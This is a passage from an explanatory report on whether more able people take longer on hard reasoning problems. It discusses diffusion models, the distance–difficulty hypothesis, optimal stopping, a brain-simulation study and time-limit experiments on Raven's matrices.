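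The researchers then let the effect of ability vary with the item's difficulty. In this exploratory analysis, abler children were slower mainly on the harder items. The coefficients also imply that the effect changes direction, as it did on the matrix test. On an easy item (difficulty −2), one more unit of ability goes with about 6 per cent less time for right answers and 3 per cent less for wrong ones. On a hard item (difficulty +2), it goes with about 10 per cent more time for right answers and 14 per cent more for wrong ones.

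Adults showed a similar pattern on syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two premises. In *Individual Differences in Rational Thinking Time*, De Neys and Dieussaert (2005) tested 199 Belgian psychology students and analysed 194. On four of the eight syllogisms, logic conflicted with belief. For example, the conclusion that whales walk is false, but it follows from "All mammals walk" and "Whales are mammals". On the other four, valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not.

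De Neys and Dieussaert measured working memory by having the students check sums while remembering a list of words. On the conflict problems, students with better working memory were more often right (a correlation of 0.24) and took longer (0.20). On the other problems, working memory had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01), and its correlation with time (0.11) was not statistically significant.

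The extra time went mainly into wrong answers. When students with better working memory got a conflict problem wrong, they took 2.2 seconds longer than when they solved a problem without a conflict, while students with poorer working memory took 0.2 seconds less. De Neys and Dieussaert suggest that the first group noticed the conflict and started to reason about it but didn't finish. Both groups took about a second longer when they got a conflict problem right than on problems without a conflict, so the weaker group's right answers don't look like quick guesses.

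Zorowitz and colleagues also found that better performers took longer than weaker ones, and that the gap was larger on wrong answers than on right ones. Lucky guesses would make the gap larger on right answers, because they shorten weaker performers' average time on those answers.

So lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, at least on these three tests. They may still exaggerate the differences that Schirner and colleagues found on the hardest matrix items. Response times for wrong answers to those items would help show by how much.

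### How far the problem is from the person's ability

More able people could also be slower on hard items because those items are closer to their level of ability. According to the distance–difficulty hypothesis, people spend the most time on items that match their ability and less on items that are much easier or harder. An item that is far too hard for one person may be a close match for someone more able, who will then spend longer on it.

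The diffusion model gives this result if we set the drift rate equal to ability minus difficulty. Evidence then builds up towards the right answer when the item is easy for the person and towards a wrong answer when it is too hard. The table shows mean decision times for two equally cautious people (a = 1), calculated with the formulas from earlier in the report. The abilities and difficulties are invented.

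| Item difficulty | Abler person (ability +1) | Weaker person (ability −1) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 seconds, over 99% right | 0.76 seconds, 88% right |
| 0 | 0.76 seconds, 88% right | 0.76 seconds, 12% right |
| +2 | 0.76 seconds, 12% right | 0.33 seconds, under 1% right |

The more able person is faster on the easy item and slower on the hard one, although both people require the same amount of evidence before answering. The model predicts the same pattern when only right answers are counted, because in its basic form a person's right and wrong answers to an item take equally long on average. So the reversal that Schirner and colleagues found is not by itself evidence that more able people are more careful.

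Lyu and Bolt (2024), in *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time*, tested the hypothesis on data from 5,929 people who took a 75-item mathematics placement test at an American university. For each answer, they subtracted the item's average response time from the time the person took, then plotted the result against the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. These adjusted times were longest when ability and difficulty were nearly equal, where people had about an even chance of being right, and got shorter as ability rose above or fell below difficulty.

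The children's balance-beam study used a formula that the psychometrician David Thissen proposed in 1983:

log response time = average + person's slowness + item's time demand − γ × |ability − difficulty|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, not its direction. In the children's data, γ was 0.13. Children took about 33 seconds on average on an item that matched their ability, 29 seconds on an item one unit away, and 25 seconds on an item two units away.

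The effect was somewhat stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. When an item was close to a child's ability, wrong answers took longer than right ones, but when it was far too easy or far too hard, right answers took longer. The researchers suggest that children who miss a very easy item may have rushed it, while those who get it right may have paused to check for a trick. On a very hard item, a child may be tired or frustrated by then and give up quickly.

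These studies support the distance–difficulty hypothesis, but they don't show that the diffusion model explains it correctly. In the model, less able people answer very hard items quickly because the evidence they gather strongly favours a wrong answer, so they should do far worse on those items than if they guessed blindly. Zorowitz and colleagues found that only 12 of the 384 versions of their matrix items had a success rate below the 25 per cent expected by chance. Some of those 12 may have been below it by accident, since only about 62 people answered each version.

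Lyu and Bolt give a more plausible reason. Someone who can tell that they don't know how to solve an item may guess and move on, while someone with an even chance of solving it has a reason to keep working but isn't sure enough to answer at once. On this view, people divide their time sensibly, and less able people stop early on hard items because more time would help them less.

Lyu and Bolt also build on the point that specific knowledge, such as having met a rule before, can make an item easier for one person than for another of equal ability. This can explain why the time-on-task effect often changes direction with difficulty. When an item is easy for someone, knowing something specific about it makes it easier still, so they answer faster and are more often right. When an item is far too hard, a little specific knowledge brings it close enough to their level to give them a reason to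 keep working, so they answer more slowly and are more often right. Lyu and Bolt simulated 10,000 people answering 200 items on this assumption and reproduced many of the patterns previously found between leftover time and leftover accuracy. In their account, what people know affects how long they take. Extra time may help them use that knowledge, but it would do little for someone who lacked it.

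### A model in which abler people are always faster

Whether the change of direction requires extra caution depends on how we relate drift to ability. *Two interpretations of the discrimination parameter* (Tuerlinckx and De Boeck, 2005) connects the diffusion model with item response theory by setting drift equal to ability minus difficulty, as in the table above. It also shows that when people require more evidence before answering an item, the item separates abler people from weaker ones more sharply, because noise determines fewer answers.

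In *Cognitive psychology meets psychometric theory* (2011), van der Maas and colleagues argued for a different relationship in tests of ability. In their model, the drift rate is ability divided by difficulty. Both are positive, so the evidence builds up towards the right answer however hard the item is. A less able person needs more time, but will get the item right if given enough. If two people are equally cautious, the more able one is faster on every item.

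The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The more able person has an ability of 2 and the less able person 1. The easy item has a difficulty of 1 and the hard item 4.

| Person | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, a = 1 | 0.76 seconds, 88% right | 0.98 seconds, 62% right |
| Abler, a = 1 | 0.48 seconds, 98% right | 0.92 seconds, 73% right |
| Abler and more cautious, a = 1.3 | 0.64 seconds, over 99% right | 1.49 seconds, 79% right |

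When both people are equally cautious, the more able one is faster on both items. When the more able person demands 30 per cent more evidence, they are still faster on the easy item but much slower on the hard one. This can happen without them becoming more cautious on the hard item, because the same extra caution adds little time when the evidence is good and a lot when it is poor.

If drift depends on the ratio of ability to difficulty, as in the model of van der Maas and colleagues, the matrix results suggest that more able people are more cautious. If drift depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, the results can be explained without greater caution. The ratio model seems well suited to simple speed tasks but is less convincing for hard matrix items, where someone who doesn't think of the right kind of rule may gather no useful evidence.

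### Signs of caution or persistence

Caution and persistence both make people slower. Cautious people check a possible answer before accepting it, while persistent people keep looking when they haven't found one. For each explanation, the table shows whether we would expect the abler of two people to be slower if that explanation alone applied.

| Explanation | Right answers to a hard item | Wrong answers to a hard item | An item midway between their abilities |
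|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesses | Yes | No | Only on right answers |
| Distance from ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Greater caution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greater persistence | Yes, because of late successes | Yes | Yes, especially on wrong answers |

The last column is the most useful for separating the effects of caution and persistence from the effect of distance. If one person's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty and another's is one unit below, the item is equally far from both, so distance alone would give them the same average time.

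Majumdar and Bhaktha's model allows this comparison because it includes both an effect of distance and a separate speed for each student. On one PISA item, a student one unit above its difficulty has an 80 per cent chance of being right and a student one unit below has a 20 per cent chance. If the two students work at the same general speed, the model predicts a median time of 55 seconds for both, because they are equally far from the item's difficulty. But abler students tended to work more slowly, and with this included, the model predicts about 60 seconds for the abler student and 48 for the weaker one.

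Distance between ability and difficulty also doesn't seem to fully explain the results of Zorowitz and colleagues. The average difficulty of their items was close to the average person's ability, so more able people were closer to the hard items and weaker people were closer to the easy ones, by roughly equal amounts. Over the whole test, these effects should almost cancel out, leaving little correlation between ability and average time, but the correlation was 0.43. If distance explained the times, the weakest people should also have sped up on the hardest items, but they kept the same pace.

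Zorowitz and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They suggest that a high score partly reflects a tendency to slow down and answer carefully, especially on the hardest items. If so, carefulness may have raised some people's scores, and it would be misleading to attribute their carefulness to high ability. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring g with separate tests, although careful people may score higher on those too.

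The same results could occur if weaker performers tried less. The online participants could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents, and PISA results have no consequences for individual students. Someone who isn't trying will answer quickly and often wrongly, on both easy and hard items. Zorowitz and colleagues excluded people who answered in under three seconds on four or more items, but people who looked at each item briefly and then guessed would have stayed in the data.

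The placement test mattered more to students, because the university used it to decide which mathematics course they should take. Students took longest on items whose difficulty was close to their ability. If abler students had also been much slower in general, the longest times would probably have shifted towards items that were somewhat easy for them. This suggests that abler students were not much slower once the distance between ability and difficulty is taken into account, although the shape of a curve is only indirect evidence. The remaining difference was also small in the balance-beam study. On an item that matched the average child's ability, one extra unit of ability went with about 2 per cent more time for right answers and 5 per cent more for wrong ones.

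De Neys and Dieussaert give a different argument against general caution as the explanation. If students with better working memory simply read more carefully, they should have been slower on all the syllogisms, not only on those where belief and logic conflicted. This is a reasonable test, but the result is inconclusive. On the no-conflict problems, the correlation between working memory and time taken was 0.11. With 194 people, that is compatible with true values from about −0.03 to 0.25, which includes the 0.20 they found on the conflict problems. When they analysed only right answers, the two correlations were closer, at 0.16 and 0.11. The students with better working memory may have been somewhat slower on both kinds of problem.

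A better test would give people a good reason to try and have them produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list, which would remove most lucky guesses. The researchers would measure g separately and time wrong answers as well as right ones. For each item, they would compare people whose ability was above the item's difficulty with people whose ability was the same distance below it. If the abler people were still slower, the distance between ability and difficulty could not explain the difference in time.

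To tell caution from persistence, researchers would also need to know when each person first found an answer. The balance-beam game could provide this, because children move a group of creatures into place and then press a separate button to submit their answer, but the study recorded only the total time. If abler children took longer to submit an answer after putting it in place, that would suggest caution. If they took longer to choose an answer, they might be more persistent, or they might have had more ideas to try. Including a few items with no solution would help rule out another explanation, that children take longer because they are close to the right answer. But abler children might still take longer on these items because they think of more rules to test before giving up.

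## Should a decision on a hard problem wait until its parts are solved?

People who take a long time over a hard matrix item may be putting off a decision until they have worked out what it depends on. Schirner and colleagues think they are right to do so. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A hard item breaks down into easier sub-problems, some of which break down further.
2. Choices at a higher level depend on the answers to the sub-problems below them.
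3. Those answers come at different times, so the solver has to keep the early ones in working memory until the later ones are ready.
4. Someone who makes a higher-level choice too soon lacks some of the evidence for it and is jumping to a conclusion.
5. Therefore, a higher-level decision should wait for the answers to its sub-problems.

This conclusion is about the order of the steps, not how long they take. Someone who solves four sub-problems in three seconds each and only then decides still answers in about 12 seconds. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't imply that able people should be slower than others.

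### A matrix item, one rule at a time

The first three premises come from *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990). In one of the paper's sample items, each cell contains a shape with lines through it, and three rules determine the missing cell.

- **Shape.** Every row has one diamond, one square and one triangle. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing cell needs a square.
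- **Shading.** Every row has one cell with dark lines, one with striped lines and one with clear lines. The bottom row still needs the dark ones.
- **Direction.** The lines are vertical throughout the top row, horizontal in the middle row and slanted in the bottom row, so the missing lines must be slanted.

Three of the eight options contain a square, but only one of them also has dark, slanted lines. Someone who has found only the shape rule has to guess among those three. Someone who has found only the shading rule would be attracted to another wrong option, which has dark lines but the wrong shape.

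Carpenter and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 students who thought aloud as they solved such items. They published the full record of one average student working on an item with the same structure. Adding up the times in that record shows that the student named the shapes after about 4 seconds, mentioned the lines after 7 and was describing their directions after 12. The student first looked at the options after 17 seconds and chose one after about 23. Talking probably slowed the student down, but the item is one of the easiest in the test, so the record suggests that 12 seconds leaves little time for a hard one.

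All the students worked in this piecemeal way, usually with several seconds between rules. In this experiment and a second one with 22 students, the average error rate was 16 per cent on items with a single rule and 59 per cent on items with three or four. In about half the errors on items with several rules, the student had failed to mention at least one rule or feature. Students may have made these omissions because they answered too soon, or because they couldn't see the rule and would have missed it however long they waited.

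Some items don't fit the second premise so well. Carpenter and colleagues describe one whose cells contain rectangles, curves and straight lines. The rules appear only when the solver groups the figures by whether they are horizontal or vertical. Grouping them by shape, which is the obvious choice, doesn't reveal the rules. The solver therefore has to make a high-level decision about grouping first, and tests it by working on the sub-problems. Deciding early does no harm if the solver can go back and try another grouping. The argument for waiting is more convincing for the final answer, which the solver usually can't take back.

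Two computer programs that Carpenter and colleagues wrote to imitate students illustrate the value of going back after a failed attempt. The first solved 23 of 34 items, as many as the median student. It tested all the possible rules at once and could not keep track of them when an item had three or four. The second solved 32 items. It tested one rule at a time, kept a list of its goals and could abandon a grouping that had failed. It could also find a more abstract kind of rule than the first program, so better organisation does not fully explain its higher score.

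### Keeping the parts in mind

Carpenter and colleagues tested the role of working memory with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They taught 45 students a method for solving it. To move the largest disc, the student first has to move all the discs above it, which means first clearing the largest of those, and so on. Even knowing the method, the students had to remember where they were in it. Their errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with their errors on Raven's matrices, and they made more errors on moves that required more new goals.

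The difficulty may come from focus as well as memory. In *Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence*, 40 adults memorised either two or four rules, each linking a shape to a picture. When a shape appeared, they had to watch for its picture and press a key. Only one rule applied at a time. Everyone could recall all the rules before and after each round, but having four rules instead of two reduced accuracy more among people with average IQ scores than among those with high scores. The average-IQ group was worse at focusing on the rule that applied.

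Waiting doesn't solve either problem. If anything, it makes the memory problem worse, because the longer a solver holds the first rule in mind, the more likely they are to forget it. Writing each rule down would avoid this.

### When waiting pays

Suppose an item has four rules, and the answer is right only if the solver gets all of them right. If the solver is right about each rule 95 per cent of the time, and mistakes on different rules are independent, the chance of a right answer is

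0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81.

If the solver is right about each rule only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of getting a four-rule item right falls to 24 per cent. If extra time raised that 70 per cent to 95, the chance of a right answer would rise by 25 percentage points on a one-rule item and by 57 on a four-rule item.

The mistakes may not be independent, because a tired or distracted solver could get several rules wrong together. The whole answer would then be right more often than these figures indicate. At the extreme, if a solver gets each rule right 70 per cent of the time but always gets the rules either all right or all wrong, the whole answer is also right 70 per cent of the time.

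The value of checking one rule also depends on how reliable the solver is on the others. If the solver is 70 per cent reliable on all four rules, raising one to 95 per cent increases the chance of a right answer from 24 to 33 per cent. If the other three are already at 95 per cent, the same improvement increases it from 60 to 81 per cent. People therefore have the most reason to keep going when they have done the earlier work well and are nearly finished.

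### When part of the work is enough

The solver doesn't always need every rule. If only one option in the sample item had contained a square, the shape rule alone would have justified choosing it. Test designers try to prevent this by including wrong options that satisfy some of the rules. People who have to draw the missing figure themselves do need every rule. A solver choosing from a list needs to wait only for results that could change the choice.

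Experts may also recognise a good answer without working through the steps. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) compared more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players with the best moves found by the chess program Stockfish. Players took longer when the position was more complex or when the best move was only slightly better than the next best. Even after the researchers adjusted for these differences and for the time left on the clock, faster moves were better. They excluded each player's first 15 moves, which players often memorise, so the result doesn't simply reflect rehearsed openings.

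Sunde and colleagues suggest that experience sometimes gives a player a strong intuition or good information early, so that further thought adds little. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show that players would choose better moves if they hurried. A position, like a test item, may be unusually hard for a particular player, which would make the move both slow and poor.

Working longer on one problem also leaves less time for others. Suppose a student with one minute left could either raise the chance of a right answer on one item from 50 to 60 per cent or attempt a new item with a 40 per cent chance of success. The first choice adds 0.1 expected marks and the second adds 0.4. The student should move on, even if some rules of the first item are still unsolved.

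### Stopping without knowing how hard the problem is

Deciding when to stop thinking is harder when we don't know in advance how hard the problem is. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) works out when to stop in that situation. In its model, a person chooses between two options, such as two things to eat, and receives noisy evidence about how good each one is. Each second of thought subtracts the same amount from the value of the choice. The person doesn't know which option is better or by how much.

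The diffusion model described earlier has a fixed boundary, which is the best policy for someone who knows how much better one option is but not which one. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, that person can put it down to noise and carry on as if starting again. Someone who doesn't know the size of the difference should instead conclude that the options are probably almost equally good. More thought would then reveal little, and a wrong choice would do little harm, so they should stop deliberating. Their boundary should therefore shrink towards zero over time.

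The earlier formula for the odds of a right answer, e^(2av), assumes a fixed boundary. With a changing boundary a(t), the odds for an answer given at time t are

e^(2 × v × a(t)).

So if the boundary falls, later answers to the same problem are less accurate. The table uses invented drift rates and a boundary of 2 / (1 + t). Fudenberg and colleagues found that a boundary of this general shape is a good approximation to the best policy. The last column shows what would happen on the harder problem if someone else decided when the person had to answer.

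| Time | Easier problem (v = 1), own choice of time | Harder problem (v = 0.5), own choice of time | Harder problem, imposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 88% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| 3 seconds | 73% right | 62% right | 81% right |
| 7 seconds | 62% right | 56% right | 91% right |

When people choose how long to take, the answers they give at 7 seconds come only from decisions in which the evidence has stayed weak. When they are required to answer at 7 seconds, the answers also come from all the decisions in which the evidence became strong early. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, an earlier version of the paper, use this distinction to explain how slower decisions can be worse even though more time brings more information.

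Mixing easy and hard problems adds to the effect, just as varying drift rates made slow answers less accurate in the basic diffusion model. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that accuracy falls with decision time on average if the person has accurate expectations about the problems they will face. A person can therefore stop at the right moment and still give a late, wrong answer.

The model can also explain differences between people. People who lose more by taking time will answer sooner and be right less often. Slower people can then be more accurate overall even though each person's slower answers are less accurate, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cara.

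A matrix item differs from a choice between two snacks in ways that affect when to stop. A wrong answer loses the whole mark however hard the item is, so the solver can't assume that a mistake on a hard item would matter little. The evidence may also arrive in jumps, which makes progress a better guide than time alone to whether to continue. A solver who has found three of four rules may know exactly what is missing, and the earlier calculation shows that finishing is then especially valuable. A solver who has found nothing after three minutes has a much better reason to stop.

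We also can't infer from the lower accuracy of people's slow answers that they stop thinking at a sensible time. Fudenberg and colleagues show that almost any pattern of speed and accuracy could result from optimal stopping if the loss from thinking longer can change over time in any way.

### A simulation of hasty decisions

Schirner and colleagues looked for a brain mechanism that would let some people delay a decision longer than others. They built a separate computer model for each of 650 people in the Human Connectome Project.

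They started with a scan that traced the nerve fibres between 379 regions of the person's brain. Each region in the model contained excitatory cells, which increase the activity of the cells they connect to, and inhibitory cells, which reduce it. A second kind of scan, made while the person rested, measured functional connectivity, or how closely the activity of different regions rose and fell together. The researchers then adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between each pair of regions. More excitation made two regions more synchronised, and more inhibition made them less so. They continued until the model's functional connectivity matched the scan's, with an average correlation above 0.97.

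Next they connected each model to a small circuit that chooses between two options, A and B. The cells for each option excite one another and inhibit the cells for the other, so only one option can win. Option A is correct and its cells receive slightly stronger input, but partly random background activity can still put B ahead. The circuit has chosen when the frontal cells for one option fire 40 times a second.

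The researchers first tested this circuit without the brain models. When the background inputs to the two options were less synchronised, the circuit decided faster and made more mistakes. Schirner and colleagues explain that synchronised inputs push both options up or down together, which gives the evidence more time to have an effect. Unsynchronised inputs can push one option ahead early, making it hard for the other to catch up. Stronger background input also made the circuit decide before much evidence had built up.

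The circuit took longest to decide when the correlation between its inputs was about 0.5, and became faster again as the correlation approached 1.

The researchers also tested the circuit's working memory by giving it one option to remember and then presenting the other as a distraction. Weaker background input made the memory harder to overwrite but also harder to store. This fits the idea that slow, careful reasoning and quick reactions benefit from different settings.

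### How well does the simulation fit the people?

In the human data, functional connectivity had a correlation of 0.13 with the time people took to give correct answers on the matrix test, so it accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in their times. Its correlation with g was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. With 650 people, a true correlation much above 0.1 would be unlikely to give such a low result.

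People with higher connectivity also tended to be slower on both easy and hard items, whereas people with higher g were faster on the easy items and slower on the hard ones. Connectivity may therefore be related to a person's general pace, but it doesn't explain why people with higher g slow down when the items get harder.

The paper's graphs make the link with response time look much stronger, because they show averages for 20 groups of people sorted by response time. Each group has about 32 people, so averaging inflates the correlation, as it did for g and response time. Suppose we measure connectivity on a scale where its variance is 1. Response time accounts for 0.13², or 0.017, of this variance, which leaves 0.983. Sorting people by response time preserves almost all of the first part, but averaging divides the second by about 32.5, reducing it to 0.030. The expected correlation between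 the group averages is then

√(0.017 / (0.017 + 0.030)) ≈ 0.6.

The same data would give a correlation of about 0.8 with five groups and 0.3 with 120. None of these figures measures how well connectivity predicts one person's speed.

Schirner and colleagues found an even higher correlation between the 20 averages, about 0.87 judging by its p-value. This is more than we would expect from the correlation of 0.13 between individuals, perhaps because a few extreme response times weakened that correlation. But even if the true correlation between individuals were 0.2, connectivity would explain only 4 per cent of the variation in response time.

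The brain models add little independent support, because their result largely repeats the result from the scans. Synchrony in the models also correlated at 0.13 with people's response times, but the researchers had fitted the models to each person's connectivity, and synchrony and connectivity correlated with each other at 0.92.

As a further test, the researchers linked the models to the decision circuit, trying 90 pairs of frontal and parietal brain regions as the source of its background input. They compared the circuit's decisions with people's matrix scores, again using group averages. Decision time correlated significantly with the scores for 57 pairs, but accuracy for only 19. The match in accuracy matters more for the argument, because waiting is useful only if it leads to better decisions.

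Even a closer match would not have tested the argument for waiting, because the circuit made a single choice between two options from a steady stream of evidence. It had no rules to find, no sub-problems to solve and no partial results to combine. The simulation shows how a circuit can make fewer mistakes by gathering noisy evidence for longer, but it does not show that a high-level choice should wait for lower-level results. Carpenter and colleagues provide better evidence for that, because they studied people solving problems with several parts.

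Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may be one of potentially infinitely many that could explain the data. For example, when they fitted a model to the same average data 1,000 times, the simulated brain activity was almost identical each time, but the connection strengths varied considerably. The link between synchrony and slow, accurate decisions also depended on a rule that adjusted the inhibition within each region to keep its average firing rate constant. When they switched this rule off in a simplified two-region model, decisions became faster and less accurate as excitation increased, instead of slower and more accurate.

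The public accounts of the study were less cautious. According to the Bernstein Network press release *Intelligent brains take longer to solve difficult problems* (2023), less synchronised brains jump to conclusions instead of waiting for "upstream brain regions" to finish the necessary steps. But the decision circuit had no such steps to wait for, and the people scanned were at rest, not solving problems. The press release also quotes Petra Ritter, the senior researcher, as saying that the virtual brains "match the intellectual performance and reaction times" of the real ones. The virtual brains matched the scans closely but poorly predicted how fast an individual solved the matrix items.

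Michael Schirner, the study's lead author, told Dolan (*Intelligence and thinking speed*, 2023) that "intelligence is related to the synchrony of the brain". The correlation of 0.02 between connectivity and g doesn't support this. He also rejected the idea that smarter people have faster brains, although people with higher g in his own study were faster on both tests of simple speed. Ritter told Dolan the study had shown that people who have more time and consider more evidence find better solutions. But the researchers never varied how much time people had, so they could not measure how extra time affected people's answers.

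## Does taking more time make an answer better?

Someone who spends 70 seconds on a matrix item may be checking a good answer or stuck. Kyllonen and Thomas (2020) explain in *Using Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* that response time on hard items mixes the time people spend working with the time they persist before giving up. An experimenter therefore has to change the time available to find out what extra time would do.

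When experimenters do this, people with less time usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. De Boeck and Jeon describe the usual curve, on which accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. It can be written as

accuracy after t seconds = ceiling − (ceiling − chance) × e^(−rate × t)

More time helps someone whose accuracy is still rising steeply, but it does almost nothing for someone who has reached their ceiling, even if that ceiling is low. For example, if someone chooses among eight options, guessing gives them a starting accuracy of 12.5 per cent. If their ceiling is 80 per cent and they close half of the remaining gap every 20 seconds, they will be right 46 per cent of the time after 20 seconds, 63 per cent after 40 and 72 per cent after 60. Lohman fitted this kind of curve to test data to estimate each person's speed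 and their ceiling, which is how well they could do with unlimited time.

### Chosen and imposed speed

*Spontaneous and imposed speed of cognitive test responses* (De Boeck, Chen and Davison, 2017) compared answers to a cognitive test with and without a time limit on each item. The limits lowered accuracy. But within each condition, faster answers tended to be more accurate, even after adjusting for each person's ability and speed and each item's difficulty and time demands.

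An invented example shows how both results can be true. Dev answers equally difficult matrix items, half with no time limit and half with a 30-second limit. In each condition, he concentrates well on half of the items and badly on the rest.

| | Concentrating well | Concentrating badly | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 s, 90% right | 50 s, 70% right | 40 s on average, 80% right |
| 30-second limit | 20 s, 80% right | 30 s, 50% right | 25 s on average, 65% right |

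In both conditions, Dev's faster answers are more often right. But the limit makes him less accurate whether or not he is concentrating. If he noticed that his 30-second answers were better than his 50-second ones and decided always to stop at 30 seconds, the answers that now take him 50 seconds would become even less accurate.

De Boeck and colleagues similarly suggest that their results arise because people's mental capacity varies during a test. Differences in familiarity with the items could also produce these results. Under either explanation, hurrying would not improve the answers.

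The time limits also changed how some items functioned, so De Boeck and colleagues could not describe the loss of accuracy simply as lower effective ability. The familiar finding that fast answers have less of an advantage on harder items holds with or without time pressure, according to De Boeck and Rijmen (2020) in *Response Times in Cognitive Tests*.

### Raven's matrices with a time limit

Gonthier limited the time for the whole test instead of for each item. He randomly assigned students to three groups, which all took the same 18 Raven items. The 97 undergraduates described at the start of the report had as long as they liked, another 99 students had 20 minutes, and 99 more had 10 minutes. Both timed groups read a warning about the limit and saw a countdown clock while they worked.

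| | No limit | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 18 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Average time per item | 40 s | 34 s | 28 s |
| Average time for the whole test | 11.9 min | 10.1 min | 8.0 min |
| Average confidence in an answer | 63% | 56% | 52% |

Students given 20 minutes scored 1.3 points lower than students with no time limit, even though they finished with about half of their time left. Scores were lower still with a 10-minute limit, but that further drop was not statistically significant.

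Few students ran out of time. In the 10-minute group, 84 of the 99 students attempted every item, and the others left a total of only 40 items unattempted. Answering all 40 correctly would have raised the group's average score by only 0.4 points, much less than the gap of almost 2 points between this group and the group with no time limit.

The students hurried from the start when they had a time limit. They took about 30 seconds on the first item with no limit, but 21 seconds with a limit of 10 or 20 minutes. Gonthier points out that they couldn't know how hard the later items would be, so saving time early made some sense. A tester who has to impose a limit could tell people how long the test usually takes.

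Under the time limits, people reduced their time most on the hard items. The average time on the sixteenth item fell from 73 seconds with no limit to 45 seconds in the 10-minute group, while on the fourth it fell from 22 to 20. Yet accuracy dropped by about the same amount throughout the test. Gonthier suggests that the extra time people choose to spend on very hard items brings diminishing returns, and that a partial solution often lets them do better than chance.

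Students under time pressure were also less accurate than other students who spent the same time on an item. Gonthier concludes that pressure changed how they thought as well as how long they spent. They may have accepted weaker evidence or checked less. Constructive matching is the strategy of working out the missing figure before looking for it among the options. Students under pressure reported using it less, but they did not report eliminating options more, so they may have guessed more. The countdown may also have made them anxious, but Gonthier did not measure anxiety.

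This comparison at equal times is weaker evidence than the difference in scores, because students chose how long to spend on each item. In the invented example, when there is no limit, Dev answers in 30 seconds if he is concentrating well, and 90 per cent of those answers are right. With a limit, he answers in 30 seconds if he is concentrating badly, and only 50 per cent are right. Something similar may have happened in Gonthier's experiment, but it probably explains only part of the difference, since slow answers were not clearly worse than fast ones in the group with no limit.

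Slow answers were less accurate on average in the 20-minute group, and the 10-minute group showed a similar but less certain pattern. This overall pattern did not differ between the groups by a statistically significant amount. On the hardest items, the advantage of fast answers shrank or reversed under the time limits, and this shift was larger with 10 minutes than with no limit. Gonthier suspects that only the more able students worked fast enough to have time for a slow answer at the end.

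In the same experiment, students with good working memory don't seem to have owed their advantage mainly to taking longer. With no time limit, a student with very good working memory (two standard deviations above average) took about 10 seconds longer per item than one equally far below average. With a 10-minute limit, the first student was about 2 seconds faster per item. Yet the estimated gap between their scores was 4.1 points with no limit and 5.8 with the limit, a difference that could easily be chance. Groups of about 100 are too small to rule out a moderate effect of taking longer.

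### Do time limits change who does best?

If a time limit lowers everyone's score by about the same amount, the test still ranks people correctly. Gonthier's experiment can't test this directly because each student took the test under only one condition. De Boeck and Rijmen report a study by Davison and colleagues that used two parallel versions of a test, one with strict time limits on each item and one with lenient limits. Scores on the two versions correlated at about 0.80. If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen people would come in the same order on both versions about 80 per cent of the time. Some of the reversals would happen even with identical limits, because no test measures ability perfectly.

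Huang (2010), in *Measuring speed of numerical reasoning*, found that some of the remaining difference was due to speed. In the study, 181 college students answered 74 numerical reasoning items. Each item was timed for half of the students and untimed for the other half, so Huang could compare timed and untimed answers to the same items. A single dimension of ability could not adequately explain the timed answers, so Huang added a second dimension for speed. Speed also helped predict students' scores on the ACT, an American college admissions test, even after accounting for their numerical reasoning level, though this could be because the ACT is also timed.

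A timed test may therefore be acceptable in a study that only needs a rough ranking, but it is a poor way to find out how hard a problem someone can solve. Gonthier particularly advises against time limits when testing people who are likely to do very well.

### Deadlines and instructions to hurry

Experimenters can also make people answer faster by telling them to hurry. Kyllonen and Thomas warn that people interpret instructions such as "work as quickly as possible without making errors" differently. A deadline leaves less room for interpretation, but it may change when people decide they have enough evidence.

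In *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect*, Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen (2020) compared the two methods directly. Twenty-four people judged the direction of moving dots. They read an instruction to be fast in some blocks and to be accurate in others, and each instruction came with and without a 1.35-second deadline. The same people then judged which of two circles flashed more often. A new group of 24 repeated the flashing task with an added deadline of 0.68 seconds, because the original deadline had put little pressure on people in that task.

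Instructions to hurry and deadlines both made people faster. Katsimpokis and colleagues fitted diffusion models to the answers and found that instructions to hurry mainly lowered the amount of evidence people required from the start of a decision, while deadlines mainly made that amount fall more steeply as the decision went on. Late answers under a deadline are therefore likely to be less reliable, as in the earlier model with a falling boundary. These decisions took only about a second, though, and on a matrix test people can also respond to a deadline by skipping a rule or choosing a different strategy.

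### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

Waiting seems most likely to help when a wrong answer comes to mind at once. The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the problem is to work out how much the ball costs.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

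This problem is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is meant to measure whether people resist a tempting answer and think further. Another asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. The third asks when a patch of lily pads covers half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake after 48 days. The answer is 47 days, not 24.

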